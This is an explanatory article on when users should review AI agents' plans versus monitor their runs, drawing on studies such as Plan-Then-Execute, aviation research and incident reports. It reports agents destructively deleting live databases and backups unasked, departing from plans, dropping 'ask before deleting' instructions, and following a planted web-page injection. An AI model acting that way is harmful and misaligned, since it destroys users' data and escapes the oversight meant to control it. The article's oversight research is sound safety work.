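# Reviewing an AI agent's plan before it acts versus monitoring the agent while it acts

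## What does a user check before an agent acts, and what while it acts?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. An action, also called a tool call, is one operation performed through a tool, such as editing a file, running a command or clicking a button. Because agents work on real software, a mistake can delete a file, leak a password or send money to the wrong account. To guard against such mistakes, a user can read and correct the agent's plan, its written list of steps, before it starts. While the agent carries out the task, a period called the run, the user can approve single actions, watch, and stop the agent when something looks wrong.

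*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on agents, describes how an agent works as a loop in which the model infers a next step, uses a tool, observes the result and bases the following step on that observation. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) expresses much the same idea in notation, writing an agent as a policy π(a_t | h_t, o_t, g, c). This is a rule that selects the action a_t at step t given the user's goal g, the constraints c, the latest observation o_t and the internal state h_t the agent has built up so far. The notation helps explain how a run can differ from its plan, since the agent writes the plan using only the earliest observations and picks each later action using newer ones.

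### One task, from request to result

Suppose an employee at a small company asks an agent to move the company's old customer database to a new format and remove duplicate records.

Before typing the request, the employee can limit what the agent can do. The employee might give the agent a copy of the database instead of the live one, or a login that can read records but not change them. The employee might also write a deny list of operations that the agent may never perform. These limits apply to any task, and the employee sets them without knowing what the agent will propose.

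The agent then looks through the tables and writes a plan:

1. Back up the old database.
2. Create tables in the new format.
3. Copy every customer record into them.
4. Treat records with the same email address as duplicates and merge them.
5. Delete the leftover records.
6. Connect the company's website to the new database.

In plan review, the user reads this list and edits, approves or rejects it before the agent carries it out. Some tools enforce this order with a plan mode, in which the agent can investigate but cannot make changes until the user approves. The fourth step of this plan may need changing, because a married couple may share an email address, and an agent that merges on email alone will combine them into one customer. An employee who knows the customers may notice this and change the rule to require a matching name as well. Because the agent has not altered any data yet,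 the employee only has to edit one line of the plan.

After the plan is approved, the agent makes the backup, creates the tables and copies the records. Before the agent deletes anything, the software around the model pauses it, shows the employee the exact command and asks whether to allow it. This is a permission prompt, a request during a run for the user to allow one specific action. The prompt includes details that the plan lacked, such as the table's name and the database's address, and one wrong detail can cause a disaster.

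In July 2026, an AI agent wiped a developer's live database because one address in a command was wrong. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5, a model made by Anthropic, directly to the database of a personal web project. According to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a Russian-language report based on the developer's own post, the agent gave the live database's address where the command expected a "shadow" database, a disposable one that the tool empties before rebuilding it. The reset hit all 22 tables. Backups saved only part of the contents, although the developer could reconstruct much of the rest from other sources. The agent had not needed manual confirmation to run the command. A permission prompt would have shown the address, but to catch the mistake the developer would still have had to recognise it and know what the tool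 does to a shadow database.

Between prompts, the agent works without asking. The employee can monitor it, which means watching the run as it happens, with the power to redirect the agent or stop it at any time. To do this, the employee follows the trace, which is the record of the agent's actions, their results and its comments. If the old database held 12,000 customers and the trace shows that the agent copied 9,000, an attentive employee can stop the run before the agent deletes records or switches the website over.

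How much time a person has to stop an agent depends on the action. At PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, an agent deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds with one request to the hosting provider, as Jacobs reported in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. The agent was trying to fix a mismatch in login credentials, and nobody had asked it to delete anything. The provider's system carried out the request without requiring confirmation. A person watching the screen could hardly have read and understood the command in time to stop it.

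After the agent reports that it has finished, the employee can still compare the number of records, open a few dozen of them, read through the trace and try the website. Zhu and Cai argue that this check must compare the actual state of the system with what the user asked for, because the model's own assessment of its success is weak evidence. By this stage, how much harm a mistake does depends largely on whether the backup from step 1 works.

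### Four forms of oversight, and the place of the permission prompt

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, give these activities names. They interviewed 17 experienced developers who use coding agents and sorted their supervision into four forms of oversight work:

- **A priori control** means giving instructions and setting limits before delegating a task. The read-only login and the deny list belong here.
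- **Co-planning** covers the goal-setting that user and agent do together before execution, such as drafting a plan. The employee's change to the duplicate rule is an instance.
- **Real-time monitoring** means observing the agent as it works and intervening when needed, for example by halting the run when the record counts disagree.
- **Post hoc review** means examining and correcting the output after execution, as the employee does with the finished database.

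The chronological order partly reflects the interview questions, which asked about the periods before, during and after a run, and the researchers call it an organising device rather than an exact representation. Still, the developers separated co-planning from real-time monitoring without prompting, and this matches the distinction between reviewing a plan and supervising the run. The other two forms fall outside this comparison but affect it. For instance, a run on a disposable copy needs much less watching than a run on the live database.

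Plan review is part of what Dhanorkar and colleagues call co-planning, which also includes breaking a large job into small ones and giving the agent a piece of code to start from. A narrower sense is better suited to comparing plan review with monitoring. In this sense, co-planning means that the user and agent write and revise a plan together, and the user can edit its individual steps. The line between co-planning and a priori control is not entirely clear. The researchers at first disagreed over whether to merge the two, but kept them separate because configuring fixed controls differs from actively steering an agent.

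Permission prompts are harder to classify. The interview study's examples of real-time monitoring are reading logs and reasoning traces, and pausing or stopping the agent. Answering a prompt is approval in advance, like approving a plan. But it covers one action within a run that has already begun, and the user has the exact command in view and the earlier results available, so it counts as review at the execution stage. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of agents as everyday assistants for jobs such as trip planning and currency transactions, has a similar division. Users first edit a step-by-step plan. The agent then converts the edited plan into a sequence of actions, which come up one at a time, and users have a separate role at that stage.

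Prompts and watching should also be treated separately during the run. Chen and colleagues list plan preview, step confirmation, and the power to interrupt, pause or take over as different mechanisms. The last two differ greatly in practice because the agent stops at a prompt until the user responds, but keeps working if a user who is only watching leaves.

| | Plan review | Permission prompt | Watching |
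|---|---|---|---|
| **When it happens** | Before the agent starts the task | During the run, before one action | During the run, as actions happen |
| **What the user sees** | A description of the intended steps | One exact action | The trace as it grows |
| **What the decision covers** | The whole task | That action only | Whatever the agent would do next |
| **If the user does nothing** | The run does not start | The action does not happen | The agent continues |
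| **Example from the database task** | Changing the rule for duplicates | Refusing a deletion aimed at the wrong database | Stopping when the record counts disagree |

Because the agent waits for an answer, a prompt is probably the safer arrangement for an irreversible action. But the prompt can still come too late. Zhu and Cai warn that approval requests may be too frequent or too technical, or may come after the meaningful decision. When the employee sees the command that deletes leftover records, the agent has already decided which customers count as duplicates. The command may be correctly written and still remove a real customer, and the employee couldn't tell that from its wording.

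Not every action warrants a prompt, either. Chen and colleagues tie the degree of oversight to the possible damage. For low-risk navigation, logging and a check afterwards may be enough, while high-impact actions generally require a preview, a confirmation or explicit approval. They say designers should explicitly decide how much oversight to require for financial transfers, deletion, credential handling, permission changes and messages to outsiders. In the database task, the agent could read tables freely but would have to stop before deleting records or switching the website over.

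### Catching errors and predicting the run

One question in comparing plan review with monitoring is whether users catch more consequential errors before the run or during it. Consequential errors are those that would cause real loss or a wrong result if nobody corrected them. Counting all errors would be misleading. If the agent misspells a column name, the database returns an error message and the agent will usually try again, so a user who points out the mistake saves only a few seconds. If the agent merges two customers into one, every command may succeed and the company may send one person's invoices to the other. Correcting the plan's rule for identifying duplicate customers therefore helps the company more than catching twenty misspellings during the run. It also matters when the user notices an error, because a user who reads in the trace that the agent has just deleted the live database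 has detected the error too late to prevent it.

The other question is whether approving a plan tells the user what the agent will do. That depends on plan adherence, which is how closely the agent's actions match the plan it stated beforehand. There is no single way to measure it. An agent could carry out all six steps of the database plan in order but still merge on email alone after the employee had changed that rule. It would score perfectly on a measure that checks only the order of the steps, but a measure that compares their content would record the departure that matters to the customers.

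The checks a user makes before and during an agent's work depend on each other. Plan review prevents errors only to the extent that the agent follows the plan. If users correct ten serious mistakes in a set of plans and the agents act on seven of the corrections, review has prevented seven errors, however carefully the users read. Some users assume the agent will follow the plan. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers treated the plan as a faithful stand-in for the agent's actual work. Monitoring also depends on the plan, because a strange action is harder to tell from a necessary one when the user has no plan to compare the trace with.

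A real migration in February 2026 resembled the invented one. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to put a new website on the same cloud infrastructure as his existing course platform. He used Terraform, a program that creates and destroys servers, networks and databases according to a written description. Tom's Hardware, in *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*, reported that he had forgotten to supply the file that records what already exists, so the agent created duplicates. Grigorev stopped it halfway, had it identify the duplicates and then supplied the file, expecting the clean-up to continue. Once it had the file, the agent issued a "destroy" command that wiped the set-up of both sites, including 2.5 years of course records and the snapshots he had counted on as backups.

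Fortune (2026) traced the accident to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which caused the automation to misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published in his newsletter alexeyondata, Grigorev calls the migration strategy "reasonable" and attributes the problems to how he executed it. If he is right, someone who reviewed only the strategy could reasonably have approved it and still lost the data. Amazon's support staff helped him restore the database in about a day. He has since stopped the agent from running Terraform commands, and he now reviews every plan it presents and runs any destructive action himself.

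## Which errors can be seen in a plan, and which appear only in the run?

Reviewing the strategy would probably not have prevented Grigorev's accident, but other errors can be seen by reading the plan. The usefulness of each kind of review therefore depends on when an error first becomes visible, which is often later than when it began. Chen and colleagues distinguish between the two. A failure that appears during a run may come from the agent's training or from permissions that somebody set too broadly beforehand. For a user deciding when to check, it matters more when the error becomes visible.

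### Errors that a reader can find in the plan

If the agent in the database example misread its goal as a general clean-up, its plan might include a step that removes customers who haven't ordered anything for two years. The employee can strike out that step. Merging records on email alone is a wrong approach, because the agent understood the goal but chose a bad method.

The six-step plan also never has the agent compare the number of records in the two databases before it deletes the leftovers. An omission like this is harder to notice than a bad rule, because the reader has to think of the check unaided.

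*Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), a test of how well language models plan, sorts planning errors into six categories. These include misreading the user's objective, leaving the task incomplete, and faulty logic, such as an impossible order of steps or a missing prerequisite. Language models grade each plan against a reference solution, which the employee doesn't have, so the employee must rely on knowing the business.

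How much a plan reveals also depends on its detail. "Delete the leftover records" does not specify which table the agent will delete from. If the plan contained the full command and the database's address, the employee could check both before the run. But the agent often cannot write the command in advance because it does not yet have the results the command depends on. A longer plan also takes longer to read.

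### Errors that first appear in the run

During the run, the agent has to supply the details that the plan left out. Zhu and Cai say it must choose the right subgoal, fill in a command's arguments (specific values such as a file name or an amount), recognise when an observation is incomplete or hostile, and stop for the right reason.

A wrong argument can make a good step harmful. For example, the plan may rightly call for deleting leftover data, but the agent's command may name the live customer table. The command still runs because it is well formed. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026), a paper on tracing agents' failures to their causes, uses "invalid invocation" for a different error, in which a request is so badly formed that the tool call fails, for instance because a field is missing.

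The environment may also differ from what the agent expected. Suppose 400 of the old records have an empty email field. An agent that compares the fields literally will treat them as identical and merge 400 different people into one customer. It might have noticed the empty fields while looking through the tables, but not if it sampled only a few rows. Conditions can change after the agent writes the plan, too. As Chen and colleagues point out, an action that was sensible when the agent chose it may hit the wrong target by the time it takes effect. If customers keep ordering through the website while the agent copies their records, the newest orders will be missing from the new database.

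Plan review also cannot catch errors caused by malicious text that the agent reads during the run. While looking up the new database format, the agent might open a web page where an attacker has planted an instruction to send the customer table to an outside address. Chen and colleagues explain that the user's wishes, ordinary page content and an attacker's text can all arrive in the same stream of observations. The employee could not have found the instruction in the plan, because the agent wrote the plan before it opened the page.

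Agents also misread accurate information. If the copying program reports 9,000 records copied and 3,000 skipped, and the agent takes in only the first number, it may go on to the deletion. An agent may also depart from a sound plan by skipping a step or adding one. Chen and colleagues describe agents that lose an instruction such as "ask before deleting" over dozens of intermediate steps but keep making progress. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), another study of agents' failures, includes a category for actions that contradict the agent's own reasoning. A user who reads the agent's comments but not its commands would miss this kind of error.

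*AgentRx* (2026) gives some idea of the proportions. It labels the root cause of the critical failure in four sets of failed runs, each containing 39 to 45 runs:

- Misread tool output caused between 20.5% and 34.1% of the failures.
- Departures from instructions or from the plan caused between 18.2% and 33.3%.
- Misunderstanding of the user's intent caused at most 15.4%, and none in one set.
- Invalid invocations caused 2.2% in one set and none in the other three, which fits the expectation that agents usually recover from an error message.

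Plan review may catch more of the serious errors on some tasks than this first suggests, because the mix of errors varies with the task. On τ-bench, a benchmark of service tasks that agents carry out through tools, requests that left out necessary information caused a further 33.3% of the failures. A plan could have exposed some of these failures if the agent had written down how it meant to fill the gap. Together, incomplete requests and misunderstood intent caused almost half of the τ-bench failures, against 19%, 9% and 7% in the other sets. The percentages also count all failures equally, however serious, and a user could not always have noticed the root cause.

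### Errors that may appear in neither

A false assumption that the agent never states can pass both plan review and monitoring. Suppose the old database has an empty marketing field for customers who refused promotional email, and the agent assumes that empty means consent. "Copy every customer record" looks right in the plan. During the run, every command succeeds and the record counts match. The company learns of the mistake when customers who had refused promotional email complain about receiving it.

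An employee who knows the old convention might ask about it. The employee could also tell the agent to list its assumptions next to the steps, which would make some of these errors visible in the plan. Errors from assumptions the agent fails to list would still be missed.

### Management by consent and management by exception

Aviation researchers studied a similar division of work long before language models could act. Under management by consent, an aircraft's automation proposes an action and waits for the pilot's approval. The Airbus A320, for example, will not start a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enables it. Under management by exception, the automation acts unless the pilot stops it. Plan review and permission prompts follow the principle of management by consent, while watching a run is management by exception.

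The 206 airline pilots surveyed in *Automation management strategies: pilot preferences and operational experiences* strongly preferred management by consent, mostly because it kept them in control. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, the workload was high or the task was less critical.

Consent helps only if the pilot can tell a bad proposal from a good one. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. The pilots flew eight descents, each with a different conflict, while responding to clearances, which are instructions from air traffic control. Some were goal conflicts, in which the clearance itself was at fault. The researchers' earlier paper, *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (1999), gives the example of a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft's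 current one. The others were implementation conflicts, in which the automation carried out the clearance inappropriately.

The pilots often failed to detect the conflicts and so let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They were particularly bad at detecting implementation conflicts, and most often missed those in which the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attributed this to poor feedback from the system and to the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. High trust in air traffic control also contributed to poor detection, according to Olson's dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), which apparently covers the same experiment.

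Automation can do more than a pilot expects. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) explains that some flight computers delete all the altitude restrictions stored for the descent when the pilot changes the landing runway. The designers assumed that the pilot would want to build a new descent, but if the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the aircraft to meet the old restrictions. Pilots often miss the deletion because they have no reason to look for it.

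People may also miss an error when the right information is on the screen. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page they needed still missed the error, because the page was crowded with similar-looking numbers. A person reading a long command in a permission prompt could miss an error for the same reason.

A misread goal in an agent's plan resembles a goal conflict between pilots and their automation, and an unplanned deletion resembles an implementation conflict. If the parallel holds, users will find it easier to judge what an agent intends to do than how it will do it, even when they can approve both. The parallel is loose, though, because pilots train on their automation, which follows fixed rules, while an agent may handle the same request differently each time.

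### A model of expected loss

A small calculation shows how these differences affect the value of each review. For each possible error, let:

- *p* be the chance that the error occurs
- *c* be its cost if nobody corrects it
- *v* be the chance that plan review catches it
- *m* be the chance that run-time review, meaning prompts and watching together, catches it
- *s* be the share of the cost that the user can still avoid at that point

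Without any review, the expected loss from an error is *p·c*. Plan review leaves a fraction 1 − *v* of that loss. Run-time review then catches a fraction *m* of the remaining errors and saves a share *s* of the cost of each, which leaves 1 − *m·s*. Adding up over all errors gives:

Expected loss with both reviews = Σ *p·c*·(1 − *v*)·(1 − *m·s*)

The following figures are invented. They compare a misread goal, which is fairly likely and fairly easy to see in a plan, with a wrong deletion, which is less likely, more harmful, and very hard to see in a plan.

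| Error | *p* | *c* | *v* | *m* | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread goal | 0.2 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Wrong deletion, met at a permission prompt | 0.05 | 400 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 1 |

Each error has an expected loss of 20, so the total without review is 40. Plan review alone cuts the loss from the misread goal to 10 but the loss from the deletion only to 19.6, for a total of 29.6. Run-time review alone cuts the loss from the misread goal to 20 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.4) = 17.6 and the loss from the deletion to 20 × (1 − 0.14) = 17.2, for a total of 34.8. With both reviews, the total is about 25.7.

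Plan review is the better single choice here, but this result depends on the inputs:

| Expected loss | No review | Plan review only | Run-time review only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the figures above | 40 | 29.6 | 34.8 | 25.7 |
| Wrong deletions four times as common (*p* = 0.2) | 100 | 88.4 | 86.4 | 76.2 |
| Deletion noticed only afterwards (*s* = 0) | 40 | 29.6 | 37.6 | 28.4 |

Run-time review does better than plan review once the chance of a wrong deletion exceeds about 0.16. At the original chance of 0.05, the two would be equal if users caught 40% of wrong deletions at the prompt instead of 14%, so the comparison depends heavily on the measured detection rate. In the last row, the employee has neither a prompt nor a backup, so *s* falls to 0 for the deletion and watching does not reduce that loss.

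### Where the model is too simple

Multiplying the two factors is correct only if a user who misses an error in the plan is still just as likely to catch it in the run, which is doubtful. An employee who doesn't know that married couples share email addresses will probably approve the merging rule and then see nothing wrong with the merged records. If the two reviews catch the same errors as often as the figures allow, the loss with both is 27.2 instead of 25.7.

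Reading the plan can also change how the user watches the run. A user who remembers that step 1 is a backup may notice that the trace doesn't show one. But Olson reports that pilots of highly automated aircraft tend to check particular instruments to confirm what they expect, and are therefore less likely to detect unexpected actions. By analogy, reviewing a plan might help a user notice skipped steps but do little to help them notice unplanned ones.

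The model also gives *m* and *s* fixed values, although both change during a run. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied this problem in a proposed form of air traffic control where aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only for exceptions. Four controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher worked through an incident in which an aircraft lost its radio and altitude reporting near other traffic. They considered taking control of all incoming aircraft, then only the nearest, then just issuing a warning. They agreed on none of these and left the matter to the pilots.

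Dekker and Woods concluded that early intervention is hard to justify because the evidence is thin, and that late intervention leaves little time to solve the problem. Their exercise was small and exploratory, with still radar images and no strict time limit, so it cannot show how often real controllers would get stuck. But the trade-off applies to anyone watching an agent. As strange actions accumulate in the trace, *m* rises and *s* falls. With invented values, *m·s* might be 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for stopping early, 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for stopping midway, and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for stopping late. A permission prompt avoids part of this dilemma by keeping *s* at 1 for the action awaiting approval, although the user must still judge from the evidence available at that moment.

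Users can also damage a good plan. When the employee changes the duplicate rule to require a matching name, a customer who registered as both Bob and Robert will stay in the database twice. In the worked example, plan review alone saves 10.4, so it would do more harm than good if users introduced a new error costing 100 in more than about one review in ten. The *Plan-Then-Execute* study, which included tasks with flawed plans and tasks with flawed execution, provides evidence about the effects of real users' edits.

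If the agent acts on only seven corrections in ten, the effective value of *v* for the misread goal drops from 0.5 to 0.35, and the loss with plan review alone rises from 29.6 to about 32.7.

Reviewing also takes time, which the formula leaves out. Run-time review saves 5.2 on its own but only about 3.9 after plan review, because plan review has already removed some of the errors it would catch. If the user's time during the run is worth 4.5, supervising the run is worthwhile only if they skipped the plan review. If a tested backup reduces the loss from a wrong deletion from 400 to 40, run-time review alone saves only about 2.7, while plan review still saves about 10.

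## Which point of review worked better when a study included both?

The worked example used invented chances of catching each error. Measuring the real chances requires letting some people correct only the plan and others only the run, then comparing both groups with people who correct neither. *Plan-Then-Execute* did this with 248 participants, and neither point of review was reliably better. Some participants who could edit the plan restored a transaction that the agent would otherwise have left out, and some who controlled the run stopped a bad choice that nobody could have seen in the plan. But participants also made correct plans worse, and most trusted flawed plans.

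### How the experiment worked

The researchers varied whether participants could edit the agent's plan or had to accept it, and whether they controlled each action or the agent carried out the plan unattended. This produced four groups of 60 to 64 people. One group could only edit the plan, one could only control its execution, one could do both, and one could do neither. Everyone worked through the same six tasks in random order. The agent ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5-turbo, and its bank, airline and repair service were simulated.

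Participants who edited plans could rewrite, add, delete or split steps. Those who controlled execution saw each action and its arguments before the agent took it. They could approve the action, tell the agent what to change, or choose a different action and fill in the arguments themselves. This is like a permission prompt before every action, except that participants could also change the action, so the results may not hold for people who only watch an agent work.

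Two rules of the software affected the results. The agent turned each main step of the plan into exactly one action, and nobody could change the plan once execution began.

| Task | The agent's plan | What tended to go wrong if nobody intervened |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Buy 10,000 euros, then sell 5,000 dollars | Flawed: one step contained both transactions | The agent made only the first transaction |
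| 2. Repay $12,000 of credit card debt and check upcoming bills | Flawed: no step to look up the full card number | The agent used the last five digits as the card number |
| 3. Book a television repair | Flawed: the last step matched no available action | The agent sent the repair request twice |
| 4. Set a weekday alarm, with a different time on Thursdays | Correct | Very little |
| 5. Book flights from London to Amsterdam and back | Correct | Very little |
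| 6. Plan a week in Japan and book hotels | Correct | The agent chose an itinerary that did not fit the request |

The researchers graded each plan from 1 to 5. A plan scored 1 if it did not cover the request, and 2 if it covered the request but broke the format, for example by putting two actions in one step. It scored 3 if at least one step pointed to the wrong action, 4 if details were missing or wrong, and 5 if it contained everything the agent needed. The unedited plan scored 2 in task 1, 3 in tasks 2 and 3, and 5 in the other tasks.

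Execution accuracy is the share of runs that ended in the correct result. The researchers compared the agent's actions with a reference sequence and allowed harmless extra actions, such as an additional flight search. They also used a stricter measure that required an exact match.

Calibrated trust records whether a participant's trust was deserved. After seeing the plan, each participant answered yes or no to whether carrying it out could give a correct outcome. The score for one plan is:

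Calibrated trust = 1 if the participant trusts a plan of quality 5 or distrusts a plan of quality 4 or below, and 0 otherwise

A similar score for execution compares the participant's trust in the result with whether the result was correct.

### Accuracy depended on where the error was

The table gives execution accuracy for all participants and tasks.

| Task | No involvement | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
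|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Currency (flawed plan) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 2. Credit card (flawed plan) | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 3. Repair (flawed plan) | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| 4. Alarm (correct plan) | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 5. Flights (correct plan) | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 6. Japan (correct plan) | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| **Mean** | **0.54** | **0.53** | **0.47** | **0.56** |

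The groups did not differ significantly overall. Participants who did both kinds of review had the highest mean, but it was only two percentage points above the mean for those who did neither. The results for individual tasks are more informative because the tasks differed in where the error lay.

In task 1, nobody succeeded without editing the plan, while 10% to 13% (about 14 of 121 people) succeeded with editing, a significant difference. Those who succeeded split the overloaded step in two, so the agent made both transactions. People who controlled only the execution had no way to add a step, so their failure is not evidence that they overlooked the missing transaction. With most agents, a user who noticed the omission during the run could ask for the second transaction.

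Task 6 showed the reverse. The plan had the right steps, which were to draw up itineraries, select one and book hotels. The itineraries did not exist until the agent produced them, so a person reading the plan could not have known that the agent would select the wrong one. Editing the plan therefore did not improve accuracy. Controlling the execution raised accuracy from 3–6% to 22–23%, which was also significant.

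Even so, more than three quarters of the people who controlled execution in task 6 got a wrong result. They had to compare the itinerary on screen with a long request that named seven attractions and fixed the date of one of them. In task 1, almost nine in ten of those who could edit the plan failed to get both transactions made. Each kind of review therefore corrected only a minority of the runs it could have corrected, far fewer than the half of misread goals that a plan reader is assumed to catch in the worked example. The somewhat larger gain in task 6 does not show that run-time review detects errors better, because the two errors may not have been equally hard to spot.

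In task 4, the agent's plan was correct and reviewing it lowered the success rate. Without any involvement, 95% of runs succeeded, but with plan editing alone only 75% did. When participants also controlled the execution, plan editing lowered the rate less, from 89% to 82%. Part of the reason may be that some participants "corrected" the request, which was to move Thursday's alarm from 7:30 in the morning to 8:00 in the evening and looks like a slip. Participants could also damage a plan with the editing tools, because deleting a step removed everything nested under it. They deleted steps 394 times, more often than they added steps (183) or split them (126), and some later asked for an undo function.

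In the worked example, plan review broke even at about one harmful edit in ten reviews. Across the three correct plans, editing lowered accuracy by an average of ten percentage points when the agent then ran unattended, and by three when the participant controlled the run. Some participants may have made a plan worse without changing its outcome, so harmful edits were probably more common than the accuracy figures show. Average plan quality fell significantly in all three tasks.

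Editing also helped flawed plans less than task 1 alone would suggest. In tasks 2 and 3, participants who could only edit the plan did slightly worse than those who did nothing, though not significantly. The average quality of the television repair plan fell after editing, even though a participant could have fixed that plan without special knowledge by deleting the last step.

### Did the two kinds of review help each other?

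Control of execution made almost no difference to mean accuracy among people who had not edited the plan (0.54 without it, 0.53 with it). Among those who had, accuracy was 0.47 without control and 0.56 with it. One possible reason is that control let participants undo damage from their own edits, as some seem to have done in task 4. Another is that people who have worked through a plan know what each action should achieve.

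A second analysis helps to choose between these explanations. When the researchers removed the cases in which an edit had made the plan worse, the means for the two editing groups rose to 0.50 and 0.58, and the gap between them hardly changed. If control had mainly helped people repair bad edits, the gap should have shrunk much more. The higher means are not evidence that editing works, because they exclude the cases in which it did harm.

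Chance may also account for part of the gap. Both editing groups did the same work before the run began, yet in task 4 one group's plans averaged 4.3 and the other's averaged 4.8. People may have edited more carefully when they knew they would supervise the run, or one group may have happened to contain better editors. The researchers tested the effects of planning and execution separately, so their tests do not establish that the two reviews reinforce each other.

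*Plan-Then-Execute* concludes that involvement in execution brings more consistent benefits than involvement in planning, but the evidence for this is thin. Among people who could not edit the plan, accuracy was two to seven points lower with control of execution in four of the six tasks, and clearly higher only in task 6. The results do support the conclusion that execution control did less harm than plan editing.

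Participants who edited plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and those who controlled execution reported more effort. Both groups were less confident about the stage they took part in than people who left everything to the agent.

### A good plan did not guarantee a good result

Accuracy rose with the quality of the plan the agent received. Runs succeeded 1.8% of the time with plans that scored 1 or 2, 59% with plans that scored 3 or 4, and 66.7% with perfect plans. Much of the jump from 1.8% to 59% came from task 1, whose plan could not succeed under the one-action rule.

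Of 717 cases in which the agent had a perfect plan, 235 ended wrongly. In 48.9% of these failures, the agent chose the right action but gave it a wrong argument, such as the wrong itinerary. In another 48.5%, it failed to produce a valid action at some step. It chose the wrong action in only 2.6%. A user who approved these plans had therefore approved the right actions in nearly every case, and the failure came from details the agent filled in later.

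These proportions depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Among participants who could not edit plans, the Japan trip alone produced about 108 of the 235 failures. Tasks with fewer choices to make during the run would have made good plans look more reliable.

### Participants trusted flawed and correct plans equally

On the three flawed plans, average calibrated trust ranged from 0.03 to 0.27 across the four groups. The 127 people who could not edit all judged the same plans, so their figures are the easiest to interpret. Only 3% to 21% of them distrusted each flawed plan. On average, about 87% said they trusted a flawed plan, about the same share as for a correct one.

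Over all six tasks, calibrated trust averaged 0.50 or 0.51 in every group. A person who answered yes to every plan without reading it would also have scored 0.50, because half of the unedited plans were correct.

The researchers had expected editing to help because, like debugging, it might put people in a critical frame of mind. But being able to edit the plans did not improve calibrated trust in any task, and lowered it in task 4. They suggest that the plans misled people by looking plausible, with a clear structure and most of the requirements covered. One participant wrote that they had mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine", but later found that a couple needed another look.

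However, trusting a flawed plan was not always a mistake. Task 2's plan was flawed, so participants who trusted it counted as miscalibrated, yet 78% of the runs succeeded when nobody intervened. In task 6, the plan was correct but almost every unattended run failed. A participant who distrusted that plan because they suspected the agent would choose a bad itinerary also counted as miscalibrated. Calibrated trust in planning therefore measures whether people recognise a flawed plan, not whether they can predict how the run will end, which is what many users want from a plan.

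The flaw in task 1 was also unusual. The plan listed both transactions in the right order with the right amounts, and it was defective only because each main step became one action. The tutorial had explained this rule, but a participant could understand the request perfectly and still forget the rule. An employee who checks whether married couples share an email address uses a different kind of knowledge.

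Even after seeing the result, most participants in task 6 misjudged whether the trip was right, including most of those who had approved each action. Calibrated trust in the outcome was between 0.28 and 0.42 after the researchers removed the plans that editing had made worse. Across all tasks, people who had more experience with automatic assistants or were generally inclined to trust automation were slightly worse at judging outcomes.

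### What an old model, paid strangers and simulated money leave uncertain

GPT-3.5-turbo dates from 2023, and many of its failures would be unusual for an agent in 2026. A current agent would probably notice that one step contains two transactions and make both, and it would produce fewer invalid actions. These improvements would remove errors from both stages, so they don't obviously favour either point of review. The remaining errors may be harder for people to see, because a more capable model writes more convincing plans and makes fewer crude mistakes. Detection rates could then be even lower than the low rates in this experiment. But a better agent might also point out its own doubts, which would make detection easier.

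The researchers recruited crowdworkers through Prolific, a platform for paid studies, and paid them £8.10 an hour plus a bonus of £0.05 for each high-quality plan and each correct result. A participant lost at most £0.10 if a $12,000 repayment went wrong. People whose own savings were at risk might read more carefully. They might also tire of reading carefully after some weeks of uneventful payments, which a study of about half an hour cannot show.

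The tasks put plan review at a disadvantage because they tested only one part of it, checking a plan against a written request. Each request contained everything the participant needed to know, and the researchers had decided in advance what counted as correct. A real traveller may know things that aren't in the request, for example that one of the children gets carsick or that a certain hotel was noisy last year, and can use them to improve the plan.

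The three tasks that people considered risky all had flawed plans, and the three less risky ones all had correct plans, so the results cannot show whether people edit badly because the plan is already good or because little seems to be at stake. The researchers also excluded four outliers who had produced more than three low-quality plans. Only people who could edit plans could have produced low-quality ones, so the exclusion makes plan editing look slightly better than it was.

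### Fewer problematic actions, but no comparable gain in stopping them

A later experiment used a live web environment instead of simulated services. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 48 participants who supervised computer-use agents, which operate websites and programs as a person would. They compared four oversight strategies that differed in how they divided work between user and agent and in how closely they engaged the user.

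Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve users' success at intervening as much when a problematic action did occur and became visible. Across all four strategies, the choice of strategy more reliably affected how many problematic actions users faced than whether they could correct them.

As in the model of expected loss, the two effects multiply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent takes 20 problematic actions in 100 runs and the user stops 30% of them, which leaves 14. If planning halves the number of problematic actions and the user still stops 30%, 7 remain. To get the same result without a plan, the user would have to stop 65% of the 20 actions. A plan can therefore be worth having even if it doesn't help the user stop a larger share of problematic actions.

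It is less clear why fewer problematic actions occurred. Users may have prevented some by removing risky steps from the plan. But writing a plan may also help keep an agent on task, even if the user approves it without reading it. Reading plans carefully matters much more if the first explanation is correct.

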